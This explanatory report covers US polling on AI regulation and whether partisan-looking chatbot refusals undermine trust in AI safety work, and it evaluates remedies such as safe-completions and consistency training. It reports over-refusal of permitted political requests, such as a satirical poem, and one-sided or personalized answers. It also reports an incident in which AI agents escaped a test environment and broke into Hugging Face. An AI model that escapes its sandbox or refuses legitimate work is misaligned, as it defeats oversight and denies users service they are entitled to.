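The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked twice in 2026 whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives these results for samples of about 1,300 adults, most of whom took part both times:

| | Too little | About right | Too much |
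|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans, February–March | 53% | 38% | 7% |
| Republicans, June–July | 58% | 31% | 9% |
| Democrats, February–March | 77% | 13% | 9% |
| Democrats, June–July | 80% | 12% | 8% |

Republicans were less likely than Democrats to want more regulation, but most still did, and fewer than one in ten thought there was already too much. The rise from 53% to 58% could be chance, since each survey included only about 500 Republicans.

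General attitudes to regulation could be enough to explain the 22-point gap between the parties in the summer. Republicans were also less keen than Democrats on regulating big technology companies in 2024, and many conservatives are sceptical of regulation of any kind.

Annenberg also grouped people by how often they had used AI in the past month. If refusals turned people against safety rules, the heaviest users should oppose the rules most, because they have presumably met the most refusals. In the summer survey, 6% of heavy users thought the government had done too much, compared with 13% of people who had not used AI (5% and 14% in the spring). Heavy users were also more satisfied with the existing rules, so slightly fewer of them wanted more regulation (63%, compared with 71% of non-users in the summer). This is weak evidence, because people who use AI every day differ from people who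 avoid it in many other ways, but it shows no backlash among users.

The Annenberg results also show why surveys need separate questions about distrust of AI and distrust of AI rules. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey, 83% of people who expected AI to have a very negative effect on the country thought the government had done too little, compared with 43% of those who expected a very positive effect. These figures suggest that if a partisan-looking refusal made someone more pessimistic about AI, that person might become more favourable to regulation, which would be the opposite of what the fourth link of the chain requires.

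Other pollsters have found majorities for regulation in both parties:

- In May 2026, 77% of Republicans and 83% of Democrats told Fox News that they put protecting the public interest first.
- Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found in April 2026 that more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, even when the question mentioned the risk of losing the lead to China.
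- Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* reports that 77% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats wanted guardrails to keep the industry safe. The poll of 1,007 likely voters came from the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which campaigns for such rules.

The most detailed evidence about conservatives comes from the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank. For *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, with large samples in five Republican-voting states and in Michigan, a competitive state. About 80% of respondents nationally wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harm to children, and 62% thought states should be free to regulate AI.

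Pollsters also asked voters when a company should face major fines or penalties. Seventy percent supported them if a company's AI gave instructions to a terrorist, and 69% if it went rogue and shut down a power plant. Only 43% supported them if it gave wrong answers to a student's questions. Support tended to be a little higher in the Republican states than nationally, especially for the most dangerous cases.

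Voters who want to fine a company for helping a terrorist want its chatbot to refuse such requests. These voters, including many in Republican states, therefore strongly support at least one kind of refusal, and complaints about political poems don't appear to have changed that. The survey didn't ask about refusals of political requests, so respondents didn't have to weigh one kind against the other.

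Toscano and Stone then tested whether the issue could affect votes. They randomly varied a hypothetical candidate's party and position on AI, and asked people whether the position made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Trump voters favoured Republicans who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. The researchers warn that people's statements about changing their vote should be taken with "a grain of salt". Their institute had publicly opposed efforts to block state AI laws, though the researchers tried to word the questions neutrally.

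### Distrust of the people who give the warnings

Focus groups from the summer of 2026 suggest that it is common for conservatives to support a safety rule but distrust the people who propose it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* describes two rounds, in late July and mid-August, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show how they feel about a message as they listen to it.

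The messages argued for rules such as government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting and a "kill switch" for emergencies. In the first round, participants supported six such measures whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. To make a catastrophe seem plausible, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

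For the second round, the researchers replaced the three executives with an account of a real incident from July, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that this made the risk believable to people who had dismissed it as speculation. Conservatives still disliked the general idea of "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy, but they grudgingly accepted specific rules.

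This is closer to the distrust that the claim predicts than anything in the national polls. But the reasons participants gave were about executives and bureaucrats, not political bias. Musk is a prominent critic of "woke AI", so conservatives who rejected his warning along with the other two probably didn't do so because they thought all three were progressives.

Engagious doesn't report the number of participants or any scores. It wanted to find a message that works, so it didn't need to test each change separately. The second script also replaced an argument that AI makes people stupid with one that it dehumanizes them, and acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction. These changes could explain some of the improvement.

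Trust in scientists may be more partisan than views of AI's risks. Eom and colleagues conclude that AI is not a polarized issue, but that the parties differ in how much they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. They also found that 54% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans supported federal funding for research involving AI. The parties were closer on industry funding (57% and 53%). That pattern looks more like an objection to federal spending than a rejection of researchers, and most research involving AI is not about safety.

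### Whether people think chatbots are politically biased

Nobody seems to have published the most useful kind of poll, which would ask people whether chatbots are politically biased and then compare how those who say yes and those who say no view safety rules. Americans in both parties see a left slant in most of the chatbot answers they rate, but it isn't clear how many would say chatbots lean left without an answer in front of them.

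The conservative group MRC Free Speech America (2026), which regards chatbots as severely biased, discusses interviews in which chatbot users generally trusted chatbots and distrusted the news media. The group takes this as a sign that users "do not recognize the slant" of what they read. If the group is right, slanted answers often don't reduce trust, because users don't notice the slant.

Two survey questions address this indirectly. In March 2026, Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* asked 1,000 adults whether they would be comfortable using a chatbot to help them decide whom to vote for. Fifty-nine percent of Republicans said they would not, compared with 63% of Democrats and 67% of independents. In Annenberg's summer survey, 45% of Republicans and 57% of Democrats expected AI to harm the accuracy of news and information online. If the belief that chatbots favour the left were widespread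 among Republicans, they should have been more wary than Democrats on both questions. But respondents may also have been thinking of invented facts or fake videos, which are not tied to a particular party.

Few Americans would encounter a political refusal from a chatbot during an election. Van Green (2026) found in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* that 8% of adults were using chatbots for this information. Labow's figure is 21%, but it covers any kind of AI and includes people who only planned to use it. In February, Gottfried and colleagues found that about half of adults used chatbots, and 13% used them for news.

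If a quarter of the 8% received a refusal that looked partisan, and half of those people turned against AI safety work as a result, they would make up 1% of adults, too few for an ordinary poll to detect. The true number could be higher, since people also ask chatbots for jokes and poems about politicians, and many more see other people's refusals in screenshots or hear about them from politicians.

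Gottfried and colleagues asked people what technology first comes to mind when they think of AI. About three in ten named chatbots, far more than named anything else, while about one in ten named robots or science fiction. Chatbots therefore seem to be the typical AI for many Americans. In the experiment on *Nature*'s endorsement of Biden, Zhang expected distrust to spread furthest from a typical example, which suggests that distrust of chatbots could easily spread to other AI.

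### Safety and fairness as separate aims

The claim also assumes that people lump different safeguards together. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, asked 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans how important four things were when they chose an AI service, from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important):

| | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
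| **Accuracy:** consistently accurate and reliable information | 6.02 | 5.14 |
| **Safety:** measures against illegal, dangerous or harmful content | 5.65 | 5.29 |
| **Bias mitigation:** efforts to reduce bias and treat different groups fairly | 5.54 | 4.75 |
| **Aspirational portrayals:** encouraging positive social values | 4.55 | 4.43 |

Germans rated safety 0.54 points higher than bias mitigation, or about 0.3 standard deviations. Americans rated the two almost equally, with a difference of 0.11 points, or about 0.07 standard deviations. They rated the promotion of positive values clearly lower than both, and more than a full point below safety.

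That last aim is the closest of the four to what critics of woke AI object to. Google's pictures of black soldiers in German uniform are an example of a developer adjusting outputs to suit its idea of society. So it seems Americans can want protection from dangerous content without wanting a chatbot to improve their values.

Supporters of the Democrats in the United States and the Greens in Germany rated all four aims higher than supporters of other parties did, and people further to the left gave higher ratings to both safety and bias mitigation. These results make it more likely that the same people supported both. The similar averages alone don't prove this, because half the sample could have cared mostly about one and half about the other. Support for the safeguards as a whole leaned slightly left, though opposition was uncommon everywhere.

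In this survey, people who valued free speech more were slightly more supportive of AI safety measures and of reducing bias, though the link was weaker in the United States than in Germany. This was unexpected because previous research on social media had often found that such people were more opposed to moderation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people may not regard a chatbot's output as equivalent to human speech. If so, a refusal should offend fewer people's principles than a deleted post does, which is another reason to expect a smaller backlash than social media companies faced.

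The survey's wording and timing limit what it can show about political refusals. "Bias" in the question meant unfairness between groups of people, not a slant towards a party, so a conservative could give fairness a low score while caring a great deal about political balance. The safety item covered anything "harmful", which might mean nerve agents to one respondent and an insulting joke to another. The American interviews took place in March 2024, before most of the officials' attacks on woke AI.

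### What an average can hide

Poll results can stay stable even when people change their minds. If 60 of 1,000 Republicans turned against safety rules after seeing AI refusals that looked partisan, and another 60 came to support the rules after reading about the Hugging Face incident, average support would stay the same.

In Annenberg's surveys, the share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country fell only from 42% in spring to 39% in summer, but individual answers changed more than those averages suggest. The correlation between each person's two answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to the others. Some of the individual changes were probably due to carelessness or a passing mood, but many people could still have moved in opposite directions.

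A distrustful minority can also be too small for pollsters to study. The 9% of Republicans who told Annenberg in the summer that the government had regulated AI too much were about 46 people. Any percentage based on 46 people has a margin of error of at least 14 points, which is too imprecise to establish why they held that opinion. Such a group can still have more political influence than its size suggests if its members vote in primaries or write to their representatives.

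None of these pollsters asked people whether a chatbot had refused them, whether they thought the refusal was political, and how much they trusted the researchers who test AI for dangerous abilities. An existing survey could easily include those three questions. But if 8% of a sample the size of Pew's, or about 410 people, had received a refusal they thought was political, comparing them with everyone else would reliably detect only differences of about seven percentage points or more. Earlier experiments on how distrust spreads suggest an effect of four points at most, and perhaps less than one, so a national survey of 5,000 people would probably miss it.

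## Attempts to make refusals fairer and what they do for trust

Developers can try to prevent refusals that look partisan without knowing how many people those refusals turn against AI safety work. Some have made their models refuse less, others have changed what a model offers when it won't fully comply, and the federal government has set conditions on the models it buys. Tests of these remedies mostly measure the model's behavior, and very few measure whether people trust it more.

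### Refusing less often

To explain its changes to Llama 4, released in April 2025, Meta wrote that leading models "historically have leaned left" on debated political and social topics, according to 404 Media's *Facebook Pushes Its Llama 4 AI Model to the Right*. Meta reported that refusals on such topics fell from 7% to 2%. According to interest.co.nz, it also reported that fewer than 1% of responses showed unequal refusals, and that Llama 4 showed a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3 and about as often as Grok.

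If Meta's 1% means one-sided refusals as a share of paired prompts, the refusal gap between the two sides' requests can't have been more than one percentage point. The results look worse when the user's politics vary instead of the request. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, who gave models invented user biographies, tested an older Llama model as well as a Llama 4 model:

| | Refusals, conservative users | Refusals, liberal users | Gap | Ratio |
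|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.6% | 21.2% | 13.4 points | 1.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 13.5% | 3.1% | 10.4 points | 4.4 |

The newer model refused both groups much less, but the gap between their refusal rates shrank only slightly, and the ratio between the rates nearly tripled. The two models differ in size and design, so this is not a clean before-and-after comparison. Still, the results show that a company can cut refusals a great deal without treating the two sides much more equally.

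404 Media criticizes Meta for focusing on left-wing bias when researchers have much firmer evidence that AI discriminates by race, gender and nationality. A Democrat could also suspect Meta of trying to please the new administration. Presenting a change as a correction of left-wing bias might therefore win some trust from conservatives and lose some from liberals. Meta's figures describe only the model's responses, so they don't show whether trust changed.

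OpenAI made a similar change in February 2025, citing intellectual freedom. It revised its Model Spec to say that AI should let people explore and debate ideas "without arbitrary restrictions". Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* reports that OpenAI tested how well its models followed the new rules, partly in a pilot study with more than 1,000 users, and that early results showed improvement. The October 2026 version makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation of the rules. This should favour users like Dana, who explicitly asked for a satirical poem.

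It is hard to tell how much the written rules changed political refusals. When asked to repeat Wikipedia pages, GPT-5 refused fewer of them than GPT-4.1 did, which fits the new policy, but OpenAI changed many other things between those models. GPT-5.2 still declined nearly a quarter of the Oversight Board's requests for protest flyers and satirical limericks.

### Limited answers instead of refusals

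OpenAI introduced "safe-completions" with GPT-5 in August 2025. Earlier training had taught models to decide whether a request seemed harmful, then comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes training based on whether the answer is harmful instead. If someone asks how a nerve agent affects the body, the model can explain symptoms and treatment but leave out how to make the agent. When the model has to refuse, it is supposed to say why and suggest something safer.

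During training, a model's reward for an answer is its helpfulness score multiplied by its safety score, so a helpful answer that breaks the rules earns no reward. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 became safer and more helpful, especially on requests that could have either harmless or harmful uses, and that its remaining mistakes were less serious.

This works well for chemistry because the model can leave out the dangerous details and still teach the user something. A satirical poem about a senator has no such details, and if the chatbot removes the mockery, Dana gets a poem she didn't ask for.

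The method suits some political requests better. Instead of the prohibited letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities, a chatbot could write one criticising the mayor's record and tell the user what it left out. The user would get most of what they wanted, and people on the other side would have little reason to complain if the chatbot handled their requests the same way.

Telling the user about the omission probably matters. Zheng and colleagues found that people minded vague answers much less than flat refusals, but a user who later discovers a hidden omission could reasonably suspect a political motive.

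Safe-completions might do more for trust in AI safety on non-political questions than on political ones. If chatbots answer more questions about medicines, chemicals and computer security, people will have fewer annoying experiences that they associate with "safety". OpenAI's results make this plausible, though OpenAI measured the quality of answers, not what users think of safety research.

### Training a model to treat both sides alike

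A model can answer every political question and still treat the two sides differently. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, give an example from GPT-5.5. It wrote a long list of harms when asked to criticise Christianity, but when asked to criticise Islam, it declined to make "a blanket attack on Islam or any religion" and offered a more careful critique of particular practices. The phrase "or any religion" makes the inconsistency worse, because the model had not applied that rule to Christianity. One pair can't show how often this happens, so the researchers tested 50 pairs of topics, such as socialism and capitalism or Obama and Reagan.

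Most of the team work at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit best known for its warnings about catastrophic risks from AI. They trained Qwen3-14B, a small model from Alibaba, in the following way:

1. For each topic, Gemini 3.1 Pro writes one left-leaning answer and one right-leaning answer as reference points.
2. Qwen writes its own answer.
3. Gemini places Qwen's answer on a scale from 1 (like the left-leaning answer) to 5 (like the right-leaning one), and also scores how helpful it is.
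4. Qwen's reward is highest for a helpful answer near 3, the midpoint.

The researchers rewarded only helpfulness on a second set of training prompts, so that the model would learn to carry out political requests instead of avoiding them. They used about 500 prompts of each kind.

As in safe-completions, the two scores in the first set are multiplied:

*reward = balance × helpfulness*

A refusal such as "I can't help with that" favours neither side, so it might score 1 for balance and 0 for helpfulness. Multiplying the two scores gives a reward of 0. Averaging them instead would give 0.5, and the model could learn to look fair by refusing everything.

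Phan and colleagues then had GPT-5.5 judge the trained model and several larger ones. The last column comes from Anthropic's public set of paired prompts, which the training did not use:

| | Balanced wording | Helpfulness | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
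| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |

These are large improvements for about 1,000 training prompts. They suggest that developers could make their models much more even-handed without making them refuse more.

Phan and colleagues call the second measure "Helpfulness Consistency", but it averages the helpfulness of individual answers without comparing the two sides. A model that scored 100% for one side and 90% for the other would get 95%, the same as a model that scored 95% for both. The even-handedness score is therefore better evidence of equal treatment, though it still doesn't show which side did worse in the remaining 2%, or in the 47% where Grok fell short.

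The method also depends on Gemini's left-leaning and right-leaning reference answers. If the left-leaning ones are mild and the right-leaning ones extreme, the midpoint will be too far to the right. Phan and colleagues checked the reference answers for this problem, but acknowledge that they haven't tried ones written by people. Their tests cover only single questions on American and other Western politics, so the training might not work in a long conversation in which the user gradually reveals a political opinion.

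AI systems judged all these answers, so the results don't show whether users would trust them. *AI's Political Architecture* warns that models' ratings of political bias often differ from Americans' ratings. It also argues that people are unlikely to believe companies that grade themselves, so a developer that used this method and announced an excellent score would probably face the same doubt. Westwood and colleagues could use a test they have already built to show people anonymous answers from Qwen before and after the training and ask which seem slanted.

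### Telling users which rule applied

Consistency training may prevent some unequal refusals, but chatbots will still refuse some political requests. A company could keep its political rules separate from its rules on dangerous content and tell users which it applied. This remedy most directly addresses the spread of distrust from political refusals to AI safety work.

OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec did not fully separate political rules from safety rules. It put the ban on targeted political persuasion under the same heading, "Stay in bounds", as the ban on help with weapons.

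A company could make its refusals clearer by explaining that the request broke a rule on political persuasion, that the rule covers every party, and that it is unrelated to the company's work on dangerous abilities. If Dana believed this, she would have less reason to judge the safety work by the refusal. In the earlier formula, halving the correlation she expects between the chatbot and AI safety research halves the trust she loses in the research.

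The best evidence for this idea is Longoni and colleagues' finding that people stopped generalizing from one government algorithm to another once they read that the algorithms had different makers and little in common. But people can more easily judge two states' benefit systems separately than two sets of rules from the same company.

A label also has to be accurate. A separate filter can report which category it matched, but a model that has learned to avoid jokes about senators may not be applying a particular rule, and if a developer asks it for one, it may make up a plausible answer. The company could use a second model to compare each refused request with the written rules. If no rule applied, the chatbot would try again, which would also prevent some over-refusals.

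Labeling a refusal with its precise reason helps people reword the request until it gets through. This matters when the request is about nerve agents, but hardly at all when it is for a political poem. A company could therefore explain political refusals in detail and say less about why it refuses dangerous requests.

AI's Political Architecture recommends that companies publish similar information about each model, including when it defaults to neutrality and when it states a conclusion as fact, and that outsiders verify it. Ceren Budak of the University of Michigan also wants companies to make their values clear so that people know what they are using, according to *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) in The Washington Post. These proposals would help journalists and researchers more than Dana, who is unlikely to read a model's documentation. Nobody seems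 to have tested whether a label on the refusal itself would change her mind. Explanations for nonpolitical refusals have had mixed effects.

### Federal rules for "unbiased" AI

On 23 July 2025, Trump signed the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. It does not regulate what companies offer the public. Under "truth-seeking", a model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. Under "ideological neutrality", developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can easily see them.

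That December, the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order in a memo titled *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Agencies must write the two principles into their contracts. A vendor must provide, at a minimum:

- its policy on acceptable use
- documentation of the model, such as a summary of its training, risks and limits
- guidance for the people who will use it
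- a way for them to report answers that break the principles

An agency can ask for more, including system prompts, bias test results and details of the filters. If a vendor breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, it can lose the contract and have to pay for the model's removal.

The main argument that federal contracts build trust is that a customer as large as the government can demand information that users and researchers rarely get. An agency could ask how many prompts on each political side a model refused in paired tests, a figure Anthropic and OpenAI left out of their posts on political bias. The contracts also give companies a financial reason to correct a slant, and conservatives who don't believe Google's assurances may believe an administration they voted for.

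The opposing argument is that the order replaces distrust of companies with distrust of the government. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* notes that the order's account of ideological bias includes "unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism", which conservatives tend to criticise. Brookings thinks companies would undermine trust if they made chatbots more conservative to please officials. Schaul reports that the order made Democrats fear that AI would start tilting to the right. *AI's Political Architecture* objects that the order doesn't say how to measure bias or how to avoid sliding into censorship.

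In *Why we shouldn't let the government hit mute on AI speech*, the free-speech group FIRE objects to officials who press companies to change chatbots' answers, though it does not discuss the order. Its example is the letter from Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, about ChatGPT's ranking of Trump. Bailey had represented the state in its suit against the Biden administration for pressing social media companies in much the same way. FIRE warns that developers may have to reshape their models for each new party in power. It wants a law requiring federal officials to disclose what they say to such companies about moderating content.

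So far, the public versions of most chatbots don't seem to have moved right. Brookings tested seven chatbots in the autumn of 2025, before the memo, and found a clear shift only in Grok, on one of two quizzes. Schaul still found a left slant in most models in June 2026. The order may have had more effect on versions sold to agencies, which neither test covered.

Federal approval would probably reassure only a minority. In Pew's surveys, most people in both parties lacked confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, and the party out of power was more distrustful both times. Half the country may therefore stop trusting one administration's certificate of neutrality when another takes over. Published documents and test results would stay credible longer, because people who distrust the government could check them themselves. But under the memo, vendors give their documents to the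 agency, so the public won't necessarily see them.

### What answers reveal

All these remedies encourage chatbots to answer more political questions, or at least expose them to more scrutiny when they do. This can reduce distrust, but an answer may also reveal a slant that a refusal would have hidden.

Brookings researchers gave chatbots political quizzes. If a chatbot refused to answer, they told it up to five more times to choose one of the options. Most answered after one or two reminders, and the mainstream chatbots that answered generally leaned left. Gemini kept refusing, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more than the version before it. A critic could call these refusals evasive, but had no left-wing answers to quote. The refusals also don't show that either model was neutral, because the quiz could only measure slant from the answers a model gave.

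The Washington Post used open questions from Westwood and colleagues' study and asked six models to answer each in no more than 30 words. A reporter then recorded whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments:

| Model | Only left-leaning arguments |
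|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

GPT-5.5 gave an answer with only right-leaning arguments just once. Gab, a right-wing social media site, says it built Arya on "conservative principles", yet half of Arya's answers gave only left-leaning arguments. An earlier version of Arya was the most conservative of the seven chatbots on Brookings' quizzes. A developer can evidently train a model to choose conservative answers on a quiz without changing the arguments it gives in writing.

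The word limit made balance harder, and Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more room for context. But Gemini gave both sides 93% of the time within the same limit, so the limit can't explain why the other models did so much worse. OpenAI and Google said they couldn't reproduce the one-sided answers.

Giving both sides can also go wrong. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument in favour when asked whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. The Decoder objects that some of the right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, and that a chatbot arguing for them would be weakening facts to look fair. This objection seems right for questions with well-established answers, but it doesn't explain GPT-5.5's answers on higher taxes for the wealthy or the electoral college, where people disagree mainly about values.

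A study from October 2026 shows more directly how refusals can hide a preference. The research group Convovo asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 American midterm races, three times each, and told them not to hedge. 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, a Taiwanese news report based on Convovo's public data, gives figures from which the full results follow:

| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
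| Chose the Democrat | 1,082 (75%) | 86 (6%) |
| Chose the Republican | 29 (2%) | 952 (66%) |
| Chose another candidate | 13 (1%) | 24 (2%) |
| Refused | 313 (22%) | 375 (26%) |
| **Total** | **1,437** | **1,437** |

The widely reported figures, 97% for Democrats and 92% for Republicans, leave out refusals and other candidates, but the slant is still very large in both models. Grok's result looks quite different from its result in the Post's test, possibly because the Post used an earlier version or because choosing a candidate is different from arguing about a policy.

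Convovo then turned off web search and listed the candidates' names and parties. Grok now refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in 43. A tester who used only this version would have concluded that Grok was cautious and GPT was partisan, and would have missed most of Grok's preference for Republicans. Because Convovo made both changes at once, it isn't clear whether the missing search or the party labels made Grok refuse.

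The ChatGPT and Grok apps both refused the original question. OpenAI told TechCrunch that tests through its developer interface don't represent the experience of using ChatGPT. That is a fair point about what most voters see, but it also means that the app can refuse a question even when the underlying model has a very strong preference. Users would see that preference if OpenAI removed the refusal and changed nothing else.

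Refusing to name a candidate doesn't remove every slant either. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit that Princeton researchers ran in the last days before the midterms. They had 160 people in five states ask ChatGPT election questions through their own accounts, twice with its memory of earlier conversations turned on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side).

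With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or a little less than 0.1 points on the judges' scale. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both times with memory on. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports that chatbots were recommending candidates, so other products or wordings may produce recommendations more often.

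The average shift is too small for most users to notice, but some answers changed a lot. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off, but with memory on, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and was rated −3. For a Republican in Ohio who asked about drug prices, turning memory on moved the rating from −1.5 to 0, so shifting towards the user's side made the answer more balanced. The results are preliminary, and the two examples could partly reflect ordinary variation between answers.

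Personalization may make each user happier with the chatbot while making it less even-handed. If two voters compared the answers ChatGPT gave them and found slight differences, that could damage trust more than a refusal would.

### When answering is better than refusing

Whether a developer gains trust by answering depends on how many of the new answers look slanted, and on how much damage a slanted answer does compared with a refusal. If *p* is the share of former refusals that turn into slanted answers, answering is better when

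*p × damage from a slanted answer < damage from a refusal*

If a slanted answer does three times as much damage as a refusal, a developer should answer only when fewer than a third of the new answers would look slanted.

By this test, the chatbot should have written Dana's poem. She asked for mockery, so she won't mistake it for the chatbot's own opinion, and her opponents have little to complain about if they can get the same kind of poem about her favourite senator. But the apps were probably right to refuse to answer "Who should I vote for?", provided they refuse everyone, because Convovo's results suggest that almost any direct answer would favour one party. They can still explain where the candidates stand.

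One of the few experiments to measure trust tested this kind of help. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an AI voter guide for the 2024 election that drew its answers from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan reference site. The experiment included 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. Those who used the guide rated it accurate, trustworthy and unbiased, and they reported less hostility towards the other party than people who used their own preferred source of election information.

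A general chatbot might not earn the same ratings as the guide, which did only one job and relied on a trusted source. Westwood told the Post that neither Democrats nor Republicans trust AI to be neutral and that both are keeping it "at arm's length from their votes". The guide's users may have trusted Ballotpedia more than the AI. If so, naming a source that both parties accept could help a chatbot more than its developer's promise of neutrality.
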